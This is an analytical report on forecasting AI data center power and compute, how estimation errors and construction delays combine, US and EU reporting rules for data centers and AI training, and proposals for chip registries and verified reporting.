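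A forecaster who has only power data and assumes that compute per megawatt stays constant will underestimate future compute. At trend rates, power grows 5.3-fold over two years and compute grows almost 11-fold.

The estimate that efficiency doubles every 23 months is much less certain than the compute and power trends it is based on. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth in power runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. Even if the compute trend were exact, that range would put the doubling time for efficiency anywhere from 15 months to three and a half years.

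Both trends also come from few data points. The power trend has only six, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record. To test the compute trend, Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates of the sites in 1,000 simulations. Most gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or about 5 to 26 times over two years.

Epoch expects power and compute to diverge until 2028. The three sites due to set power records that year have about half the power the trend predicts. In June, Epoch expected compute to stall until the second half of 2027 and then return to its trend, because newer chips would make up for much of the power shortfall.

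The slowdown in power may not be real. Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the sites that will set records by 2028, but a fast builder could still add one. Epoch reported in November 2025 that xAI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of facility power 12 months after construction started, but it apparently took about 16 months. At that speed, a company could start building in early 2027 and perhaps set a record in 2028.

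### What a delay costs

Suppose a forecaster has identified the right sites but they all open *d* months late. On the target date, the world will have only the capacity that the forecast gave for *d* months earlier. If capacity doubles every *T* months:

actual capacity = forecast capacity × 2^(−d/T)

The table shows how much of the forecast capacity exists on the target date.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months |
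|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% |
| 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 6 months | 55% | 66% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% |

The formula describes a group of sites that are delayed together. A single building has either opened by the target date or not, so a one-month delay can reduce its capacity on that date to zero or have no effect.

If every site is late by the same amount, the growth rate of capacity doesn't change, but it falls if delays get longer. For example, if the average delay rises from three months to six over a year, only nine months of planned growth arrive that year. If planned capacity doubles every seven months, actual capacity then grows 2.4-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

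The formula can also be used to estimate how much the disputed delays in 2026 would reduce total capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a finding by SynMax that major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies deny. If 40 per cent of capacity arrived three months late and total capacity was doubling every ten months, the total on the target date would be about 8 per cent below plan. Longer delays would increase the shortfall, but it can still be fairly small when 40 per cent of sites are delayed.

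### How errors combine and when they cancel

Suppose that Epoch can estimate a site's compute per megawatt to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time, as it can IT power. The two errors multiply to 1.96 if both are at their limit in the same direction, but independent errors often partly offset each other. The usual way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares and take the square root:

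- two independent errors: 1.4^√2 = about 1.6
- three independent errors: 1.4^√3 = about 1.8

Epoch expects its operational dates to be within six months of the true date 80 per cent of the time. With capacity doubling every ten months, a six-month error changes estimated capacity by a factor of 1.5. If errors in dates and power are independent, this and the factor of 1.4 for power give a combined factor of about 1.7.

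Errors with a common cause are worse than independent errors because they don't offset each other. Two such errors, each a factor of 1.4, multiply to a factor of 2.0, and three multiply to 2.7. For instance, an analyst who mistakes an ordinary warehouse for an AI building will overestimate both the site's power and its number of chips.

Errors in the estimates for individual sites tend to cancel in a total if they are independent, but not if many sites share them. If 100 sites of equal size have independent errors of a factor of 1.4, their combined power should be within 3 or 4 per cent of the truth. Totals from real lists are less accurate because a few very large sites dominate them. If the cooling model overestimates every site's power by 20 per cent, the total will be 20 per cent too high however many sites there are. Errors in the assumed lag between sale and operation, or in the assumed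 efficiency of future chips, also affect many sites at once.

Attributing a chip to the wrong owner makes both owners' figures wrong but doesn't change the world total. Errors that affect every country's compute by the same proportion don't change the countries' shares. For example, if installation takes longer than expected everywhere by the same proportion, every country's working compute falls but its share stays the same.

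### Sites that are missing from the list

Datasets are more likely to include sites that are large, visible or American. A forecaster who treats these sites as typical can overestimate growth, because the largest sites have grown faster than the whole. The record for compute at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year, while the world's total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. Applying the faster rate to the world total would make a two-year forecast about 60 per cent too high.

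Adding newly found sites to a database can also look like growth in compute. Epoch's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's compute in November 2025 and 46 per cent thirteen months later. That wider coverage alone would have roughly tripled the compute it lists, even if the world's total had stayed the same.

Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of being completed. Sums of its listed sites therefore tend to be too low for future years. A sum for 2028, for example, leaves out sites that companies haven't started or announced.

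Unknown expansions of existing sites have the same effect. Epoch AI's June analysis projected that the compute record would rise to 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 and stay there until October 2027. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected 1.82 million H100e for the Colossus 2 site in early 2027, and Epoch AI now estimates that the site already has 1.475 million.

### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

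In November 2025, Epoch forecast when the first five AI data centers would pass 1 GW of facility power. The later figures in the table are for IT power. Multiplying them by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives the comparable facility power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimates of IT power | Probable date for 1 GW | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW in March | March 2026 | 2 |
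| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 490 MW in April, 946 MW in June | June 2026 | 4 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 ("borderline") | 636 MW since June | not reached | at least 8 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW in May, 676 MW at the end of November | January to July 2027 (projected) | 8 to 14 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW in November | November 2026 | 4 |

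Only two of the five sites had passed 1 GW by the end of July, although all five had been forecast to. The shortfall in total capacity was smaller: at Epoch's default peak PUEs, the five sites had roughly 4.2 GW of facility power, compared with at least 5 GW if every forecast had been right. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were well above 1 GW, which partly made up for the others.

Some of the misses had causes other than delay. Fayetteville's 636 MW of IT power implies 760 to 890 MW of facility power, so Epoch may have overestimated the site's size. At Prometheus, Epoch had counted buildings that turned out not to be for AI. In January 2026, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Epoch expected more than 1,360 MW there by late 2026. If that figure was facility power, the site has reached 60 to 70 per cent of it.

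Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have the most compute of any AI data center in 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents. It reached a gigawatt four months late, but by the end of the year it had slightly more compute than forecast.

Five forecasts are too few to measure accuracy, and some of the sites may share causes of delay, such as waits for turbines. But all five errors were in the same direction, and Epoch says that new sites are more likely to be late than early. A forecaster who gives a range of six months either side of a date should therefore probably make the late side longer.

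The outcomes are mostly estimates too, and some may be old forecasts left unchanged after their target dates passed. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected on 2 October that the site would have 676 MW on 30 November, once two gas power plants were fully running. Epoch's overview now lists the same figure as current. That could mean the plants started on time, or that nobody has found evidence of a delay yet.

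Epoch has even revised figures for past dates. In September it estimated Prometheus's capacity in May 2026 at 493 MW, and in October it lowered that to 368 MW. At the new estimate of 419,000 H100e, Prometheus was behind New Carlisle in both February and May, so the revision removes two record-setting points from the trend in compute. Refitting the trend without them changes the doubling time only from about 7.0 to 6.7 months.

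### Forecasts for 2028 and beyond

Longer forecasts can't be checked against results yet, but forecasters have revised some of them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a compute forecast with *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The group expected 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's position in AI. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031 and says this slower growth agrees with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project.

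The original forecast is for 2030 and the revised figure of 370 GW is for 2031, so the revision is larger than it looks. Europe 2031 projects that annual growth will slow to 1.25 times by 2031. Dividing 370 GW by 1.25 gives about 300 GW for 2030, roughly a third less than the original forecast. Neither forecast has been proved wrong, since the world had only about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

Europe 2031 checks its forecast of some 340 GW of added capacity against the output of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. It estimates that these machines could produce enough AI chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. The forecast would require about 40 to 44 per cent of that output. This is within the half that Europe 2031 assumes would be available, but the actual share for AI chips is another missing figure.

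Forecasts for the United States differ even more. In late 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs projected 100 GW or more of AI compute there by 2030, while RAND and others projected over 300 GW. American companies had signed deals for 13 GW in the previous two years, much of which had not been built.

### Electricity planning

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, forecasts electricity use for all American data centers, including those without AI chips. It combines planned equipment shipments with models of how much electricity each device and its cooling will use. Its latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) in 2030, or 11.8 per cent of the country's electricity. The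 full range is 521 to 843 TWh.

The report also shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the estimate:

| Changed assumption | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer installations of computing equipment | 578 | −11% |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 | −9% |
| More GPUs shipped and installed | 664 | +2% |
| AI servers busier, with higher power when idle | 782 | +20% |

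Forecasts of AI compute change most with how heavily servers are used, which companies rarely disclose. An exact chip count would not remove that uncertainty.

The laboratory's previous report gave a range of 6.7 to 12.0 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and the new range is 9.5 to 15.3 per cent by 2030. The higher numbers could reflect two more years of growth rather than a raised forecast. The new central estimate for 2030 lies within the old range for 2028.

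The highest forecasts for 2030 look doubtful when compared with the laboratory's figures. If AI data centers had 300 GW of capacity and drew 60 percent of it on average, they would use almost 1,600 TWh a year, nearly twice the laboratory's upper limit for all data centers. With 100 GW of capacity and an average draw of 60 to 80 percent, they would use 530 to 700 TWh a year, within the laboratory's range.

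Forecasting demand is harder for a local utility than for a national forecaster because the utility can't rely on errors at many sites to cancel out. The Information reports that two Wisconsin projects, by Microsoft and OpenAI, could require the main utility there to increase its available capacity from 5.3 GW to about 11 GW by the end of the decade if the projects reach the size the companies envision. Epoch's projections for the two sites in 2028 total only about 4 GW of facility power, roughly 1.7 GW less than that increase. The difference could be for later phases or reserves. If either campus stops growing early, the utility's other customers may have to help pay for unused capacity.

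### Comparisons between countries

Power data understate growth in American compute but overstate China's share of the world total. Europe 2031 puts that share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. It forecasts that the share in gigawatts will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031. If the efficiency gap stays the same, China would then have about 7 per cent of the world's compute, and less if Huawei's chips fall further behind.

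The choice of unit matters less when comparing the United States with Europe, because both use the same hardware. The main uncertainty in that comparison is which sites companies will build. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, based on a list of existing and announced sites. It acknowledges that some announced sites may never open and that other sites are not yet public, and argues that these errors partly offset each other. The first would make the forecast too high and the second too low, but nobody knows whether they are similar in size.

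### AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some capability often depend on when enough compute will exist to train a particular model. For that purpose, an error in the amount of compute becomes an error in time:

error in months = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

With compute doubling every seven months, misestimating today's capacity by a factor of 1.4 moves the forecast date by 3.4 months, and a factor of 1.8 moves it by about six. Even large errors therefore have little effect on timelines as long as growth stays fast.

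The largest training run that Epoch projects for late 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100e. In June 2026, Epoch expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to be the first single site with that many, at 3.5 million in November 2027. Epoch has since changed its assumption about the chips there and now expects 2.3 million, which is too few. The next candidate is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million in the first quarter of 2028. Cutting the Cedar Rapids forecast by more than a million H100e therefore delays the first site large enough for the run by only a few months.

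If Hyperion is late too, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have enough power by May 2028, even with today's GB200 chips. A problem that affected all the sites, such as a shortage of transformers or newer chips, would cause a longer delay.

If growth slowed, the same errors would move forecast dates further. Epoch fitted a separate trend to the power records expected through 2028 and found a doubling time of about 20 months, up from 10, but considers this weak evidence. If compute also took 20 months to double, a 1.8-fold error would move a forecast date by 17 months.

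## What governments require to be reported

Governments can require data center operators to report their sites' power capacity, power consumption and chips, which forecasters otherwise have to guess. Rules in the United States and the European Union mostly cover electricity, because grid planners need that information, and reveal little about chips. The main American attempt to collect figures on computing power ended in January 2025.

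### Computing clusters under the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that companies now had to make these reports.

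Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second at peak. The order specified no number format and did not mention sparsity, so the threshold could mean very different amounts of hardware:

- 8-bit operations with sparsity: about 25,000 H100s
- 8-bit operations without sparsity: about 51,000 H100s
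- 16-bit operations without sparsity: about 101,000 H100s

A company with 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold if their speed was measured in 8-bit arithmetic, but below it in 16-bit. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format, but a company with a cluster near the threshold could have argued for a slower one.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 settled part of this by excluding sparsity. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported every quarter whether they planned to acquire a cluster above the threshold, or to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, within the next six months. The department could then have sent them further questions. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

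Measured at 8-bit precision without sparsity, a cluster at the threshold would need about 73 MW of IT power with H100s, or 42 MW with GB200s in about 280 NVL72 racks. Stargate Abilene now has roughly 20 times the threshold capacity. Google's first building in Omaha, with an estimated 40,000 H100e, would have been just below the threshold unless Google had linked it to the later buildings and the rule counted them as one cluster.

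These reports would have included computing capacity itself, which analysts otherwise have to estimate from megawatts using assumptions about chips. The six-month horizon would also have given officials some warning of new clusters. But the public would probably have seen none of this information, because the Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing what a company asks them to keep confidential.

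President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had adopted the rule. The power to demand the reports comes from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could require them again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that act in force. The federal reporting measures of 2026 focused on electricity instead.

### The federal survey of data center energy

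EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, first tried to survey part of this industry in early 2024, when it asked cryptocurrency miners about their electricity use. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comments on a new survey and get approval from the White House budget office. EIA used an emergency procedure to start sooner. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*, the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive. EIA also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

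The U.S. Energy Information Administration collects electricity sales from utilities every year, but only by broad customer groups such as residential, commercial and industrial, so data centers still don't appear separately. Researchers have to estimate data centers' electricity use from buildings and power capacity. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* describes a Harvard-led study that found 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States and estimated that they use 82 terawatt-hours a year.

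The study's 142 facilities in Virginia account for about 15 per cent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28 per cent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Dominion's covers only its subsidiary's sales and the study counted only verified hyperscale sites. Even so, Grist considers the study's figures likely undercounts. Utilities could show the size of any undercount by reporting their sales to data centers separately.

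In March 2026, EIA started again with voluntary pilots. It used web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviewed companies in person in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each company about at least one data center in the region. The questions covered electricity, servers, on-site generation, year of construction and floor area, but EIA gave each respondent only some of them to keep the burden low. In April, the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second round would cover at least three more states and that both rounds would finish by the end of September.

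Abbey described the pilots as a way to find questions that would produce good data in a mandatory survey. The pilots can support research papers but won't count as official statistics. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November.

The proposed annual survey, Form EIA-872, would cover data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Seven NVL72 racks would exceed that, so almost any site built for AI would qualify. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that the definition of a data center includes both parts of buildings set aside for servers, with their cooling and backup power, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

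EIA expects 1,400 respondents, so its survey could reach many smaller data centers missing from Epoch AI's database of roughly 100 sites. Respondents would file once a year about the previous year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. Because the largest sites are growing so fast, the survey's national totals would be useful for correcting old estimates but a poor guide to current capacity.

Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the Federal Register notice for the survey, published on 27 November, and no statement of whether companies would have to answer. In April EIA had planned a mandatory survey, and it has the legal power to run one. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires owners of facilities engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide the information that EIA prescribes.

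Answering the new survey may not be mandatory, because EIA describes it as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its long-running survey of commercial buildings is voluntary for their owners. EIA will have to state on the final form whether answering is mandatory. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the survey then needs a second round of comments and approval from the budget office.

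If EIA makes the survey voluntary and only half the companies respond, it will have to estimate the rest of the data, and the companies that decline may be those with the largest or fastest-growing sites. A mandatory survey would reduce this problem but give a company that objects more reason to sue, as happened in 2024. This time EIA has run pilots and invited comments first, which addresses the complaint that the earlier survey was rushed.

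Form EIA-872 would capture power capacity better than chips or deployment timing. Respondents have to know their IT capacity to apply the 1 MW threshold, though EIA hasn't published the question on it. The "server metrics" in the pilots might lead to a count of servers, but that would be of little use for measuring AI compute unless it separated AI servers from ordinary ones. The year of construction doesn't show when a facility began operating.

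Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had asked for more. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they wanted annual, peak and hourly electricity use, and separate figures for AI servers and general cloud computing. Peak use would set a lower limit on a site's power capacity. The AI figure would help analysts who now have to judge whether each building is for AI.

### Utilities and grid operators

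The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law on energy permits and infrastructure, will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a sponsor's fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced the signing on 3 December. The House had passed the bill two days earlier by 249 votes to 176, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026).

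商傳媒 reports that EIA will collect the new figures by changing Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), written while the bill was before the Senate, describes a definition that covers customers whose primary purpose is to house computing, storage or networking equipment. The definition includes AI, cloud services and cryptocurrency but excludes computers that merely support another business, such as a factory's servers. The description gives no minimum size for this reporting, although another part of the bill applies only to loads of 20 MW or more.

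Electricity sales can be turned into a rough estimate of computing capacity. Suppose a utility reports that it sold 1,752,000 megawatt-hours to data centers in a year:

- average draw: 1,752,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = 200 MW
- facility power, at 60 to 80 per cent utilization: 250 to 333 MW
- IT power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4: 179 to 278 MW
- compute, at 790 to 1,240 H100e per megawatt: 141,000 to 344,000 H100e

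The last step uses the ratios for Amazon's New Carlisle site and Stargate Abilene, and assumes that all the customers are AI data centers. If half the electricity went to ordinary data centers, the estimate would fall by half. The estimate would also be too low for a site that opened during the year. A building that ran at 200 MW for only the last three months would buy about as much electricity as one that ran at 50 MW all year, so the formula would treat it as a 50 MW load.

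Sales figures also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself, as Amazon's West Texas campus will at first. Form EIA-872 could fill this gap if it included questions about on-site generation, as the pilots did. Comparing the two forms would also expose some errors, because a region's data centers shouldn't report buying much more electricity than its utilities report selling to them.

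The change to Form 861 may also make more information public than the new survey does. EIA already publishes Form 861 data for individual utilities. If it publishes data center sales the same way, readers can infer a large campus's consumption from the figures of a small utility that serves no other data center. EIA has not yet issued the revised form, and it could withhold such figures.

Grid operators collect power figures earlier because they need them before a site opens. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tracks requests, approvals and peak consumption for users of 75 MW or more, and publishes totals. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The requirement applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.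 The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has asked FERC to approve standards for data centers of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

A register of approved customers would still not show when capacity arrives. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in an October filing to FERC, the US Department of Energy asked PJM to track continuously whether projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department argued that this would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. The request does not bind PJM, but if PJM adopted it, the record would help settle disputes like the one over delays in 2026, at least for sites on its grid.

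Other proposals in Congress haven't become law. *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use* (Portuondo, 2026) reported in January that two House Democrats had introduced a Data Center Transparency Act and a bill on electricity costs. The package included reporting on water use, which can help show how a site is cooled but doesn't give its chips, power capacity or deployment timing.

### European rules on energy and training

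The European Union already requires site-level reporting. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report every year by 15 May. Owners or operators submit the figures to a European database, though in some countries they do so through a national system. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

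The reports include installed IT power, annual energy use and the date the data center started operating, although a single start date can be misleading for a campus that opens in phases. They do not include a count of AI chips. Operators instead report server capacity using a benchmark designed for ordinary processors, which is a poor measure of GPU capacity.

The European Commission's first assessment, published in 2025, found that only about a third of the data centers required to report did so in the first year. Analysts can't correct for this by tripling the reported totals, because the resulting power figure would be too high if large companies with legal departments were more likely to report than small operators, and too low if the largest sites didn't report.

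The directive requires owners to make the information public, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. But the delegated regulation treats the figures for every individual data center as commercially confidential, so a company doesn't have to show that publishing its site's power capacity would hurt it. The Commission and national governments can see each site's figures, while the public sees only national and EU-wide totals.

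Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the number of operations used in training. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that models above this level pose systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of society.

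None of this directly reveals how many chips a developer has, but training compute and training time together give a minimum. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 73 days:

- operations per second: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (73 × 86,400) = 7.9 × 10¹⁹
- chips needed at peak 8-bit speed: 7.9 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 40,000 H100e
- chips needed at 40 per cent of peak speed: about 100,000 H100e

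The Commission could use this information to check a developer's claims about its hardware, but it would not learn where the chips were or who owned them. The developer might also have many more chips that it used for other work. The public learns less because the technical documentation stays confidential, although the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

The obligation also applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. An American company whose data centers are all in the United States may therefore have to give the Commission training figures that no US federal energy form would collect.

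### Who should see the figures

Operators have reason to keep site figures confidential, because electricity use helps competitors estimate a company's costs and a sharp increase can reveal that it is expanding. Hourly figures would reveal more. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, so its start or end may be visible in the site's consumption. An operator could reasonably object to publishing the hourly data that Warren and Hawley want EIA to collect.

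Security is a better reason to hide some facts than others. An attacker could use a diagram of a site's electrical equipment or details of its backup power. Hiding the site's existence or approximate size protects it much less, because satellite images and public permits often reveal both.

The reporting burden looks small. EIA estimates that its survey would take respondents 12,200 hours in total and cost them $1,158,268 a year, Voltgrid News reports, or less than nine hours and about $830 per respondent. For comparison, a 1 MW AI data center costs $38 million under Epoch AI's cost assumptions. EIA's estimate could be too low if the survey asks for figures that operators don't already measure, such as separate electricity use for AI and other servers. Cloud companies may also have to ask their tenants for some of the answers.

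Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to answer honestly. EIA would collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which allows it to use the answers only for statistics. It could not give a site's figures to a regulator that wanted to act on them, and an employee who disclosed them could go to prison. But Europe's experience suggests that confidentiality isn't enough to make companies report. Most data centers there didn't file reports in the first year, even though the reports were confidential and legally required.

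The strict limits on EIA's data make it hard to achieve the senators' main purpose, which is to check whether technology companies keep a pledge. Seven companies promised in March to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren argues that mandatory reporting is necessary to check whether they do, and recommends publishing the data. But national totals can't show whether one company has paid its share, and EIA could not pass the companies' answers to an agency checking the pledge. That check would require a different legal basis, or figures from utilities.

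Grid planners would also benefit from figures for individual sites. Utilities use developers' forecasts to decide what to build, and often recover the cost from households. A utility could judge a developer's request better if it could compare how much power the developer had requested for earlier sites with how much those sites had used. ARI presents mandatory, standardized reporting to EIA as a remedy for poor data in grid planning. Utilities would need access to the figures for this purpose, but the general public may not.

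Unlike restricted access, publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Oracle's disclosure about Abilene, for example, let Epoch AI correct its own estimate. If a company reported such a figure only to a statistical agency, outside analysts could not compare it with the site's cooling equipment, and the agency might have no one studying satellite images. An operator that confused IT power with facility power on a confidential form could repeat the mistake for years.

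Totals can also help if they separate AI data centers from other data centers. A national total for the IT power of AI data centers would let Epoch AI check its estimate of how much American compute its database includes. A total for all data centers, like China's official one, would be much less useful. Statistical agencies also often withhold totals that would reveal one respondent's answers, so EIA might not publish a figure for a state where one AI campus uses most of the data center electricity.

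Companies seldom publish voluntarily, and hardly any developers in the Texas audit were open to it. A company that publishes alone gives information to competitors that keep theirs secret, whereas a legal duty would apply to every company. This is a good argument for mandatory publication where the public needs a figure.

The strongest case is for publishing power capacity and operational dates. Outsiders can already estimate both for many large sites, so competitors would learn relatively little from accurate figures, but planners and forecasters would learn a lot. Publishing annual electricity use a year late would also reveal little about current plans. Chip counts are harder to estimate from outside, which makes them more valuable to analysts but more sensitive, so governments have more reason to keep them confidential.

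The table compares the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | What it captures | How often | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Companies with large clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Computing power and location | No fixed interval | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Companies planning clusters or large training runs | 10²⁰ operations per second, or 10²⁶ in training | Clusters planned within six months | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Not adopted before the order's revocation |
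| Form EIA-872 | Data centers | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Energy use and probably power; chips and dates uncertain | Yearly | EIA; public gets totals | Proposed; comments until 26 January 2027 |
| Form 861 changes under BAAJA | Utilities | No minimum size known | Electricity sold to data centers | Yearly | EIA; level of publication undecided | Law signed; form not yet revised |
| ERCOT large-load process | Large power users and their utilities | 75 MW | Requested, approved and observed power | Monthly totals | ERCOT; public gets totals | In force; new approvals paused in August |
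| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | Data center owners or operators | 500 kW of installed IT power | Power and start date; no AI chip count | Yearly | Commission and governments; public gets totals | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | 10²⁵ training operations for notification | Training compute; none of the three figures directly | Within two weeks of the threshold; other details on request | Commission; public gets a list of models | In force |

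## Proposals for chip registries and verified reporting

No American or European rule now in force gives an authority a list of AI chips and their locations, and the rules rely on companies to report truthfully. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical way to check the reported figures. Several groups of researchers have proposed registries that track each chip from the factory, along with ways to check what owners declare. Most of these proposals are meant for international agreements to limit dangerous AI, but a single government could use many of the same tools.

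### Why track chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded an algorithm can copy it. Finally, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

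The fourth property is that few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data center GPU design at over 90 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia's share is smaller when chips other than GPUs are counted. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, with chips from Google, Amazon and other companies included, so a registry would need several designers to cooperate.

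In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early plan for using these properties to let a government check that nobody had carried out a large training run that broke agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched the record. An owner could evade these checks by training on chips the inspectors didn't know about, so the plan also requires governments to account for every chip from the factory onward, using a chip registry.

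### From factory to scrap

Each chip's registry entry would start with an identifier assigned at the factory. Researchers prefer a secret key stored in the chip, or a fingerprint based on tiny physical differences between chips, because a printed serial number is too easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. The registry would also need to specify whether each entry refers to a die or a package.

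Makers, sellers and resellers would then report each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and each sale would require an update. A company that installed chips in Texas and later sold them to a buyer in Norway would have to change both the registered owner and location.

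A registry would need to track the retirement of chips as closely as their sale, because an owner could easily hide a chip by reporting it as scrapped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have almost 50 failures a day. Not every failure means a dead chip, but operators would be constantly removing hardware, and the registry would need proof that they had destroyed it or returned it to the maker.

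Scher and Thiergart also describe a data center registry, which would list buildings instead of chips. It could include buildings that have no AI chips now but might hold them later. They suggest registering data centers that consume more than 1 MW, a threshold similar to the one in EIA's proposed survey.

Other proposals would extend the registry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body register chip factories as well as chips and data centers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity checks on buyers, with the aim of creating a "pause button" that could stop training runs above a set size.

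Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible such measures are and how long each would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High | under 1 year |
| Data center registry | High | under 1 year |
| Counting chips during inspections | High | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data center entrances and exits | High | under 2 years |
| Locating chips by response time | High | 2 to 4 years |
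| Locating chips by GPS | Medium | 2 to 4 years |

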